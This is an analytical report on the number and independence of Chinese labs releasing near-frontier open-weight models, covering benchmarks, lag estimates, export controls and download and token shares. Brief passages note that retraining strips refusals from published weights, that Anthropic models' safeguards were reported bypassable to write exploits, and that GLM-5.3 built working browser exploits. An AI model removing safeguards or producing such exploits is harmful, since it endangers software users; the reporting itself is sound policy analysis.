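# How many Chinese labs release frontier-class open weights, and how independent they are

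## What open weights are and why the number of suppliers matters

An AI language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, under whatever licence. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, and outsiders can use it only through the owner's service. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, while most of the strongest open-weight models since 2025 have come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and Z.ai (maker of GLM). This run of releases began in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, released its R1 reasoning model. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), the release caused the chipmaker Nvidia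 to suffer the largest one-day loss in US stock market history.

How much the rest of the world can rely on that supply depends on how many companies provide it and whether they could all stop at once.

### What a download allows

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, study how it works and retrain it on their own data. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that businesses use cheap open-weight models for routine coding, summaries, data extraction and customer service, and pay for premium models only for their hardest problems. Retraining can also remove a model's refusals of dangerous requests, and the publisher cannot prevent this.

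A publisher cannot take back a model once others have downloaded its weights. It can delete its own files, but existing copies still work, and anyone who has one can pass it on. The publisher can put the next version under a new licence, and a government can forbid use on its own territory, but neither stops people elsewhere from using the copies they have. So if a lab stops publishing, users keep its existing models but lose the ones it would have released next, and that loss grows as the old models age.

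All this starts on the day the files are released, which is often later than the announcement. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its paid service on 23 October 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), published that day, reports that Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot kept the promise, but for those twelve days K3.1 Pro was a closed model, and the company could still have decided not to release the weights.

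"Open weight" is also a weaker claim than "open source". The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) reserves "fully open" for models under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, such as Apache or MIT, and many developers also want the training code and a description of the training data. The research group Epoch AI sorts downloadable weights into three grades: unrestricted, restricted use and non-commercial. A lab's grade can change between releases. Epoch AI classes Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, as restricted use and Kimi K2.5, from two months later, as unrestricted. These terms matter a good deal to companies that need to comply with them, but they do little to stop someone who intends to ignore them.

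### Two sizes for one model

An ordinary, "dense" network uses every weight to produce each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Most large open-weight models instead use a mixture of experts, a design that splits much of the network into many parallel blocks, the experts, and adds a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Such a model has two sizes, its total parameters and the active parameters used for any one token. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison page by a firm that benchmarks AI models, gives both for four leading Chinese models. The last column is the ratio of the two.

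| Model | Maker | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Hy4 | Tencent | 774 billion | 50.2 billion | 6.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 753 billion | 40 billion | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% |

The number of active parameters determines how much arithmetic each token takes, and therefore much of the speed and cost. The total number determines how much memory the model needs, because the router may select any expert at any moment. Even when heavily compressed to half a byte per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes, far more than any single AI chip holds. Anyone may download it, but few can run it at home, so most people who use a model this size rent it from a hosting company, which needs a copy of the weights but no continuing help from the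 publisher.

### When American labs withhold

An American lab may withhold its weights by choice or because the government requires it. At present, labs mostly do so by choice. The government has made one rule about weights and, more recently, issued an order about two models.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models but did not apply to published weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. A client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes a policy of not enforcing it.

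The Commerce Department issued the order in a letter to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. It required a licence for any export or transfer of the company's Mythos and Fable models, and it treated access by any foreign person as an export, even if that person worked for Anthropic in the United States. According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, the letter was prompted by a US company, which had warned officials that the models' safeguards could be bypassed to find unknown software flaws and write working exploits. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. A second letter, on 26 June, let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and both models returned on 1 July.

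The order's legal basis is weak in places. Commerce invoked its power over emerging technologies and a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied the order to foreigners of every nationality. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued.

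Whatever the courts decide, the order worked because every request to the two models passed through Anthropic's servers. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, a letter in June could only have stopped further releases.

An order like this keeps a capability from the public only until someone else publishes a model that has it. On cybersecurity, the field that worried Commerce, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports two findings from October 2026. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber scale, matched the level that the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 also turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. If that lag holds, an American refusal to publish would keep a capability from the public for about half a year.

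A firm or country that keeps publishing weights when others withhold them is a holdout, and it determines how long withholding delays access. This also applies to people with harmless purposes, such as a hospital that will not send patient records to a foreign server. When American labs stop releasing weights, these users can get only what the holdouts release.

### Measuring "comparable"

Two measures recur in judging whether a model from a lab that still releases its weights can replace one that another lab withholds. The first is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The tests are mostly in English and mostly text. One consists of office projects that span several simulated weeks, and another grades changes to real software by whether its maintainers would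 accept them.

Artificial Analysis replaces tests as models master them, and each new version changes the scale. VentureBeat reported that the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below when version 4.0 arrived. The switch to version 5, on 27 October 2026, also changed the gap between models. Four days earlier, Willison had recorded 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the new version, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Opus 5.5 the same 58 but Kimi 46, so the gap grew from 3 points to 12 even though neither company had released anything new. Raschka (2026), a machine-learning researcher who catalogues model designs, stores each version's scores separately for this reason.

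Version 5 is the first to rely mostly on questions that the labs cannot see in advance, and open-weight models tend to do worse on those. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put them 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Epoch AI plausibly suggests that developers of open models tune harder for the public benchmarks. That would make the wider gap the more accurate one, though Artificial Analysis changed several tests at once, so the private questions may explain only part of the jump.

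The second yardstick, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and gets round the problem that models from different years took different tests. It borrows a method from school examinations, item response theory. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

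1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Steepness describes how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Epoch AI estimates all these values together from the available scores, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

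The scores have wide uncertainty intervals. Kimi K2.6, the leading open-weight model in Epoch AI's spring 2026 data, had an ECI of about 152, with an interval from 148 to 159. That interval is wider than the average gap between open and closed models at the time, which was 8 points. Artificial Analysis now has a similar scale, the Progress Index, for comparisons over time.

Points mean little to people outside the field, so analysts convert them into a lag in months, measured from when a closed model first reached a score to when an open model with the same score was released. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates this lag for 23 models that each set a new open-weight record. In June 2026 the best open model was GLM-5.2, which scored 51 points on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. By June, the best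 closed model had reached 60.

The term "frontier-class" means little without a stated gap in points or months. The measured lag in months depends on how strictly one defines "the same score" and on the day of measurement. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months when it accepted any closed model that was not significantly better than the open one, and six months when it required the open model's own estimate to be higher. The lag also grows by a day every day until the next open release. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. All these figures leave out models that the closed labs have built but not released, so the true lag is probably longer.

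### The best remaining publisher, and the event that stops them all

The open frontier is the capability of the best open-weight model at a given date. It is a maximum because a user who wants the most capable downloadable model can take the best one, whoever made it, so weaker releases don't raise it, however many labs publish them. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro scores of 54 in late April 2026, and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 52. If Moonshot had withheld its model, the open frontier would have stayed at 54. If Xiaomi had withheld its model too, the frontier would have fallen to 52. By November the leading publisher was 11 points ahead of the next on a newer version of the index, so the absence of that one firm would have lowered the frontier by 11 points.

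If a lab withholds a frontier model, its users need a substitute near the frontier, and only a few labs can supply one. Counting only those labs misses the value of a broader field to other users. Someone who needs a model that fits on a laptop, or one that is good at Arabic, may depend on a lab nowhere near the frontier.

Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, counts four substantive providers of closed models and calls the open market far more crowded. That larger number is reassuring only if the open labs would stop releasing weights for separate reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five labs publish near the frontier and each has a one-in-five chance of stopping within a year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five stop is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If there is also a one-in-twenty chance of a single event that would stop them all, such as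 a ban or a chip shortage, the chance of losing every supplier rises to about 5%, more than 150 times what it was. Doubling the number of labs to ten would barely lower it.

Such an event is a common cause, and an obvious candidate for Chinese labs is the government they share. Stanford HAI concludes that the government has played a substantial part in the growth of open-weight models, and nothing guarantees that government support will last. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) also runs the country's technology export controls. Labs can also depend on one another more loosely. If one lab builds on methods that another publishes, it will slow down when the other stops publishing, even if it fully intends to continue.

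## How many labs release near the frontier

Nine Chinese labs have open-weight models within 55 points of the best closed model on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, but only Moonshot AI has one within 35. Moonshot is about three months behind the closed labs, and the other eight are about six months behind or more. On 3 December 2026 MiniMax, which had been near the bottom of this group, announced a model that would join Moonshot at the top, but it has not yet published the weights.

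### The roster

The table lists each lab's best open-weight model, with two entries each for Alibaba and MiniMax. The sizes and Progress Index scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, as they stood around 20 November. The last column gives scores on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, and a dash means the firm's November comparisons included no score.

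| Lab | Model | Weights published | Parameters, total / active | Progress Index | Intelligence Index v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | 341 | 46 |
| Tencent | Hy4 | 20 November | 774 billion / 50.2 billion | 327 | about 35 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash 1017 | by 27 October | 552 billion / 16 billion | 324 | 33 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | by 27 October | 753 billion / 40 billion | 323 | 32 |
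| Ant Group (InclusionAI) | Ling 3.1 Flash 1019 | by 20 November | 560 billion / 25 billion | 322 | 30 |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | by 20 November | 1 trillion / 42 billion | 321 | 30 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | by 20 November | 180 billion / 6 billion | 320 | – |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 2.4T | by 20 November | 2.4 trillion / 95 billion | 318 | – |
| StepFun | Step 5 Preview | by 20 November | 600 billion / 27 billion | 318 | – |
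| MiniMax | M3.1 Flash | 23 October | 428 billion / 23 billion | 318 | – |
| MiniMax | M4 | promised | 2.74 trillion / 66 billion | – | 47 |

Hy4's "about 35" is an inference from Moonshot's 11-point lead over the runner-up in late November. Meituan and Baidu also publish weights, but neither has a model in the top twelve of the Progress Index comparison.

Larger models do not reliably rank higher within this group. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scores two points above the company's 2.4-trillion-parameter model, though it has only a thirteenth of the parameters. As of late October, DeepSeek's April flagship, the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 Pro, scored no higher than V4.1 Flash, which is about a third of its size.

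The group is also no longer all Chinese. At the end of April, Artificial Analysis found that all ten of the top open-weight models came from Chinese labs. By November, an American model, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines, had scored 31 on the Intelligence Index, which put it between Z.ai and Xiaomi.

### Published or only promised

MiniMax launched M4 on its own paid services. 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, reports that the company plans to release the weights some weeks after the launch. *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reports that as of 4 December the company's public repository held only a technical report and a notice that the weights were coming. The company had not published a licence either. Artificial Analysis therefore classes M4 as a closed model for now, and any count of models that people can download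 today should exclude it.

If MiniMax does release M4's weights, it will match Moonshot. 凤凰网's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave M4 a score of 47, level with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had gained a point since November. M4 did better on FrontierCode, a test of changes to real software (33% to 25%), while Kimi did better on Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests work at a computer's command line (68% to 56%). MiniMax's own technical report puts M4 first among open-weight models on 27 of 30 benchmarks, but *MiniMax M4 출시* points out that some of those comparisons are uneven. On one coding leaderboard, M4's score is automatic while its rivals' scores come from human votes, and another MiniMax model graded two of the finance tests.

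Other labs have recently kept similar promises. When Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 on 4 November, it said it would release the weights "in the coming days", and it did so sixteen days later, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Moonshot took twelve days to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and met its deadline. MiniMax itself published the weights of M3.1 Flash in October, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026). MiniMax will therefore probably release M4's weights, but M4 is much stronger than any model it has released as open weights, and the company can still change its mind.

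Lists of open-weight models can include models whose weights have not been released. Artificial Analysis's article of 27 October named Kimi K3.1 Pro the top open-weight model but noted that Moonshot had not released the weights. The firm's product page, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, labelled the model proprietary. Hosting by unrelated companies is better evidence of release, since they normally need the weights to run a model. Artificial Analysis lists Fireworks, DigitalOcean and Modal as hosts of the largest Qwen3.8, in addition to Alibaba's own cloud. Only Ant Group hosts its Ling 3.1 Flash, and only StepFun hosts its Step 5 Preview. Excluding these two labs for lack of outside hosts reduces the count from nine to seven.

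Z.ai and Alibaba also have newer models, GLM-5.4 and Qwen4 Max, which scored 28% and 26% on FrontierCode, slightly above Kimi. Neither was among the leaders in Artificial Analysis's open-weight comparisons in November, so GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 are on the roster instead.

### One lab, four, six or nine

The number of frontier-class labs depends mostly on the cutoff, because eight of the nine labs are close together and well behind the first.

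On 3 December, the best public model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which Raschka scores at 368 on the Progress Index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. One lab therefore counts as near the frontier if the cutoff is 35 points below the best model, and all nine do if it is 55.

Setting the threshold in months gives a count in between. By Raschka's figures, a closed model first reached 323 points on 9 June, so a lab whose model scores at least 323 is at most about six months behind. On the November scores, four labs reach 323: Moonshot, Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The count is sensitive to small changes in the scores. Kimi's score fell from 341 to 337 between late November and 3 December although the model had not changed, probably because Artificial Analysis estimates all the scores jointly and adjusts them as new results come in. If the other labs' scores fell by the same four points, only Moonshot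 and Tencent would still reach 323.

When version 5 of the Intelligence Index came out on 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 led it with 58 points. Of the labs in the roster above, only Moonshot is within 12 points of that score, and six are within 30: Moonshot, Tencent, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Ant Group and Xiaomi. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 36, higher than any of these labs except Moonshot.

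Percentage gaps on the Progress Index are meaningless because its zero point is arbitrary. Tencent's 327 is 4% below Kimi's 341 on that index, but this can't be compared with the other index, where DeepSeek's 33 is 28% below Kimi's 46. Converting points into time is more useful. Closed labs reached 323 points on 9 June and 337 points on 1 September, 84 days later, so Moonshot's lead over the labs around 323 equals about twelve weeks of progress at the closed frontier. That is a large lead, though a rival could close it with one good release.

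Both indices also average over different kinds of work, and the order of the labs changes with the kind of work. On FrontierCode in October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 25.5%, so a company that mainly wanted code its engineers would accept already had a substitute for Kimi at about a fifth of the size. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks, Kimi scored 34%, DeepSeek scored 13%, and most open-weight models scored under 10%. Someone who relied on Kimi for that work had no comparable open-weight alternative. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general command-line test, Kimi scored 67%, the highest of any open or closed model that Artificial Analysis had measured.

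Evidence from everyday use puts Moonshot at the same rank among open models as the indices do, but lower overall. Agent Arena scores models using real users' sessions with AI agents. It tracks signals such as failed commands and users confirming that a task is done, complaining or correcting the agent, and uses randomised comparisons to estimate how much each model improves on the average. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions. Its improvement over the average was 5.1%, up from 0.9% for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

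### Why version 5 widened the gap

Kimi K3.1 Pro's wider gap on version 5, 12 points instead of 3, is usually explained by the index's greater reliance on private tests. Tests with private questions or withheld answers now make up 60% of the index. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) presents the change as a way to reduce score inflation from contamination, which happens when public questions end up in a model's training data.

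The published results allow a rough check. Each test's contribution to the 12-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro is its fixed weight times the difference between the two models' scores. The four tests below account for nearly all of the gap.

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
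| HLE-Diamond (expert exam questions) | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics research problems) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

Artificial Analysis describes FrontierCode 2.0 and the CritPt subset as private, and together they contribute 4.7 points. The other two, which it does not describe as private, contribute about 6.9. The two tests that version 5 added, Terminal-Bench-Science and FrontierCode, together contribute 6.8 points. So a good part of the wider gap comes from what the new tests measure, and privacy explains only some of it.

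Open-weight models were already weak in some of these areas before the change. In April the best of them was 6 points behind the leader on the index as a whole, but Artificial Analysis found that the top three scored between 4% and 12% on the earlier version of CritPt, against 27% for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. They were also at least 15 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on a hard test of coding agents. Science and coding make up half of version 5, which also drops three older tests, including one of office work and one of reading long documents.

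Artificial Analysis also cut the physics problems in CritPt v2 from 70 to 40, removing those that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. If Kimi could solve most of the 30 removed problems too, including them had made the gap between it and the closed models look smaller.

The 12-point gap is still real. A user who loses access to a closed model would notice the loss most on hard problems and unfamiliar ones, and version 5 contains more of both. For routine work, the 3-point gap may still be the better guide.

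The scores also apply only to users who pay for the longest reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its maximum effort setting but 35 at its lowest, which costs a tenth as much per task. Kimi K3.1 Pro at full effort comfortably beats Opus 5.5 at low effort.

### Who has held the open lead in 2026

At least four Chinese labs have held or shared the lead among open-weight models this year. When version 4 of the Intelligence Index appeared in January, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 was the best open-weight model, with 42 points. In late April, three labs released stronger models within a week. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro tied for first, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored two points lower. DeepSeek may also have led briefly, since yaroslavvb lists V4 Pro among the models that beat every earlier open model. Either it came out a few days before the other two, or a later version of the index ranked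 it higher.

Z.ai had retaken the lead by June with GLM-5.2. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and probably took first place with it. Raschka puts K3 at 95 days behind the closed frontier at its release, so it matched a closed model from late March or April. GLM-5.2 had only matched GPT-5.4, which reached that level by mid-March at the latest.

Moonshot soon lost the lead. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash among the models that K3.1 Pro overtook in October. Version 5 of the index changed the order a few days later, with DeepSeek and Z.ai tied at 32 among the models with released weights. Moonshot returned to first place when it published K3.1 Pro on 4 November and has now led for a month.

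The exact dates of some of these lead changes are uncertain, but no lab could have led for more than about four months in a row. A year of such turnover suggests that if the leading lab stopped publishing, another would probably pass its last model within months.

But Moonshot's 11-point lead in late November was much larger than any in April, when 2 points separated the first lab from the third. The new version of the index, which spreads models further apart, explains some of that difference, but probably not all.

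Moonshot and MiniMax have both recently shown how quickly a lab can improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with some design changes and a large amount of additional training by reinforcement learning (trial and error). K3 scored at most 32 on version 5 and K3.1 Pro scored 46, so Moonshot gained at least 14 points in under four months without training a new model from scratch. MiniMax went from 19 points with M3 to 47 with M4. According to 凤凰网, Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, said the company was already working on M4.1 and had found a way to scale up its reinforcement learning further. A lab in the middle of the roster today could lead it by spring, which is a reason to count the whole group and not just the leader.

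However, only 23 of the 324 open models that yaroslavvb had tracked by June had set a new record for open weights.

### How many months behind

Estimates of the lag between open and closed models range from about three to ten months. Much of the spread comes from differences in the tests used and the models compared.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
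| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models on its capabilities index, January to May 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The shortest lag estimates use the single best open model and a broad average of tests. The cybersecurity estimate is for GLM-5.3 and predates Moonshot's publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag in cybersecurity may have shrunk since. The private-benchmark estimate is the most worrying for anyone who hopes to replace a closed model, because no lab has optimised its models for their particular work either.

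The lag has not shrunk steadily. Raschka finds that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release. Using a different index, yaroslavvb finds that the gap was widest in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind, and narrowest in April 2026, when DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind.

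Delays between announcing a model and publishing its weights add to the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind closed models when Moonshot put it on its paid service, and 64 days behind when the weights came out. The delay will be longer for MiniMax's M4, which has the same index score as Kimi, a level closed models reached on 1 September. If MiniMax publishes the weights at the end of December, they will be about four months behind.

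## Whose models are downloaded, adapted and hosted

Nine Chinese labs publish weights within 55 Progress Index points of the frontier, but one or two companies account for most of each kind of use. People download and adapt Alibaba's Qwen models far more than any others, while DeepSeek's models process the most text on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models. Moonshot has the strongest model but leads on neither measure.

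### Downloads and adaptations

Most labs publish their weights on Hugging Face, a website that counts each model's downloads. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there from November 2023 to March 2026. They used Hugging Face's monthly records up to July 2025 and their own daily counts after that. Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million.

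That lead depends entirely on Alibaba. Qwen models had 942 million downloads, 82% of the Chinese total. Without them, Chinese labs would have had about 210 million, less than a third of the American figure.

The pattern is stronger for adaptations. When developers retrain a published model and upload the result, they usually tag it with the name of the original. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives tagged this way came from a Qwen model and 11% from Meta's Llama. Two years earlier, Qwen's share was 1%.

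Small models explain most of Qwen's lead. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and Qwen has 44% of those downloads. Above 250 billion parameters, where the frontier models are, DeepSeek leads with 47%. By late May 2026, the tiny Qwen3-0.6B alone had 108 million downloads, nearly as many as the 119 million for the ten most popular models above 250 billion parameters combined.

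To compare models of different sizes, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age. Several labs do well on this measure among the largest models. Z.ai's GLM-5 had 20 times the downloads of the tenth-ranked model after 30 days, Alibaba's largest Qwen3.5 had 10 times, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had nearly 10 times after 90 days.

Downloads are a weak sign of use. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, including those from automated tests that repeatedly fetch the same small model. A company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers from its own copy adds only one download to the count.

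Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, dealt with some of these problems by using Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 97.6% of all downloads. For most of their analysis, they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because old models attract a lot of automated traffic. For example, the testing software for vLLM, a program for running models, still regularly downloads a small Meta model that hardly anyone uses.

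These choices reverse the order of the two leading Chinese labs. Among models created in the year to August 2025, DeepSeek had 9.6% of downloads and Qwen 4.6%. In Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen had 325 million cumulative downloads by September 2025, and DeepSeek did not pass 128 million until around January 2026. Automated downloads of small Qwen models probably explain part of the difference. Another part comes from groups that compress other people's models to run on ordinary computers. Longpre and colleagues credit downloads of the compressed copies to these groups, three of which together had over 22% of recent downloads.

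China's overall share of Hugging Face downloads depends just as much on the method. Longpre and colleagues put it at 17% for the year to August 2025, just ahead of the US at 16%, but they include image generators, speech models and search tools. Lambert and Brand, who list only language models, give a cumulative share of 56%. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, cites Hugging Face data putting it at 41% over the past year (*China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*, 2026). All three sources put China first among countries, at least for recent downloads, but they don't support a precise share.

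### Scientific papers and a concentration index

Published research offers a check on download counts, which automated tests can inflate. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models. He trained classifiers to separate models that researchers had used from those they had only mentioned, and to remove statements about using AI to help write the paper. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

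Papers that use a single model family are the most informative for judging dependence, because the researchers had to choose one. Papers that compare several families include many models for completeness. Of the 16,125 single-family papers from 2026, 44% used an open-weight family, and 49.9% of those open-weight papers used Qwen.

Dunivin's counts are detailed enough to calculate a Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. The index runs from near 0, for many tiny suppliers, to 1 for a monopoly.

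| Open-weight family | Papers | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 3,544 | 49.9% | 0.249 |
| Llama (Meta) | 1,382 | 19.5% | 0.038 |
| DeepSeek | 482 | 6.8% | 0.005 |
| Gemma (Google) | 311 | 4.4% | 0.002 |
| Mistral, GPT-OSS (OpenAI) and Kimi, squared separately | 247 | 3.5% | 0.001 |
| All others | 1,131 | 15.9% | 0 to 0.025 |

The index totals between 0.29 and 0.32, depending on whether "all others" is counted as many small families or one large one. Dozens of organisations publish open weights, but at this level researchers' choices are about as concentrated as if they were split equally among three suppliers or slightly more.

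The index treats the suppliers as independent. If a single Chinese decision could stop every Chinese lab, the labs would count as one supplier with 60.5% of these choices, and the index would rise to at least 0.41.

It also measures only current use, not how hard it would be to switch. A researcher who loses access to future Qwen models can keep using the present ones, and may find that Gemma is good enough. Papers also lag behind the market by months. Kimi appears in just 19 of the single-family papers, which reflects the models available when the research was done as much as anything about Kimi today.

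Much of Qwen's share comes from researchers in China. Dunivin estimates that, after adjusting for field and date, papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation had a 37% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9% for papers with no visible link to China. Papers in the second group were about twice as likely to use a non-Chinese open-weight model (18.5%). Science outside China therefore depends on Chinese weights much less than the headline figure suggests.

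### Tokens on hosted services

Download counts don't include people who pay hosting companies by the token to use open-weight models. OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account and publishes the number of tokens each model processes. It had more than five million developers by December 2025, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025).

Axios reported that OpenRouter's five most-used models in one week of July 2026 came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. None came from Alibaba, which has by far the most downloads overall in Lambert and Brand's data, or from Moonshot, which released the summer's strongest open-weight model that month.

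Figures for four later weeks show how quickly the shares change. The August figures come from *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek暴涨570%登顶，MiniMax等八款国产模型排名齐跌* and the September figures from *周Token消耗榜丨智谱、DeepSeek、腾讯“近身肉搏”，韩国首现上榜选手*, both on the Chinese technology site DoNews. October's come from Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), and November's from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The percentages are shares of all OpenRouter tokens, from open and closed models. They are minimums because they include only the models these articles list. A dash means the article gave no figure.

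| Week ending | Total tokens | DeepSeek | Tencent | Z.ai | Xiaomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 August | 69 trillion | 21% | 12% | – | 8% |
| 6 September | 115 trillion | 16% | 16% | 15% | 2% |
| 11 October | 172 trillion | 24% | 5% | 7% | 7% |
| 22 November | 210 trillion | 38% | 5% | 6% | – |

Three labs had almost equal shares in early September, but eleven weeks later DeepSeek's share was more than six times that of either of the other two. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 73% of tokens in the week of 9 November and 78% in the week of 23 November, so DeepSeek had about half of all open-weight tokens in the week between. The Herfindahl index for that week was therefore at least 0.27, close to the figure for scientific papers, though a different company leads there.

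DeepSeek's 38% share of OpenRouter usage is easier to replace than Qwen's 69% share of derivatives. OpenRouter's users can switch models by editing a line of code, while the makers of Qwen derivatives would have to repeat their retraining on another model family. Usage on OpenRouter can shift quickly. DoNews reports that tokens for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 fell from 9.1 trillion to 2.4 trillion in a week. An anonymous model called Ox Alpha led the ranking while it was free to test, until Z.ai identified it as GLM-5.3-Flash and ended the trial.

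### Why the measures disagree

Price explains much of the difference between token rankings and capability rankings. A million output tokens cost $15 on Kimi K3 and about $0.87 on DeepSeek V4 Pro (Gordon, 2026, *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*). In the August week above, Kimi K3 ranked twelfth by tokens, while a smaller, cheaper DeepSeek model ranked first.

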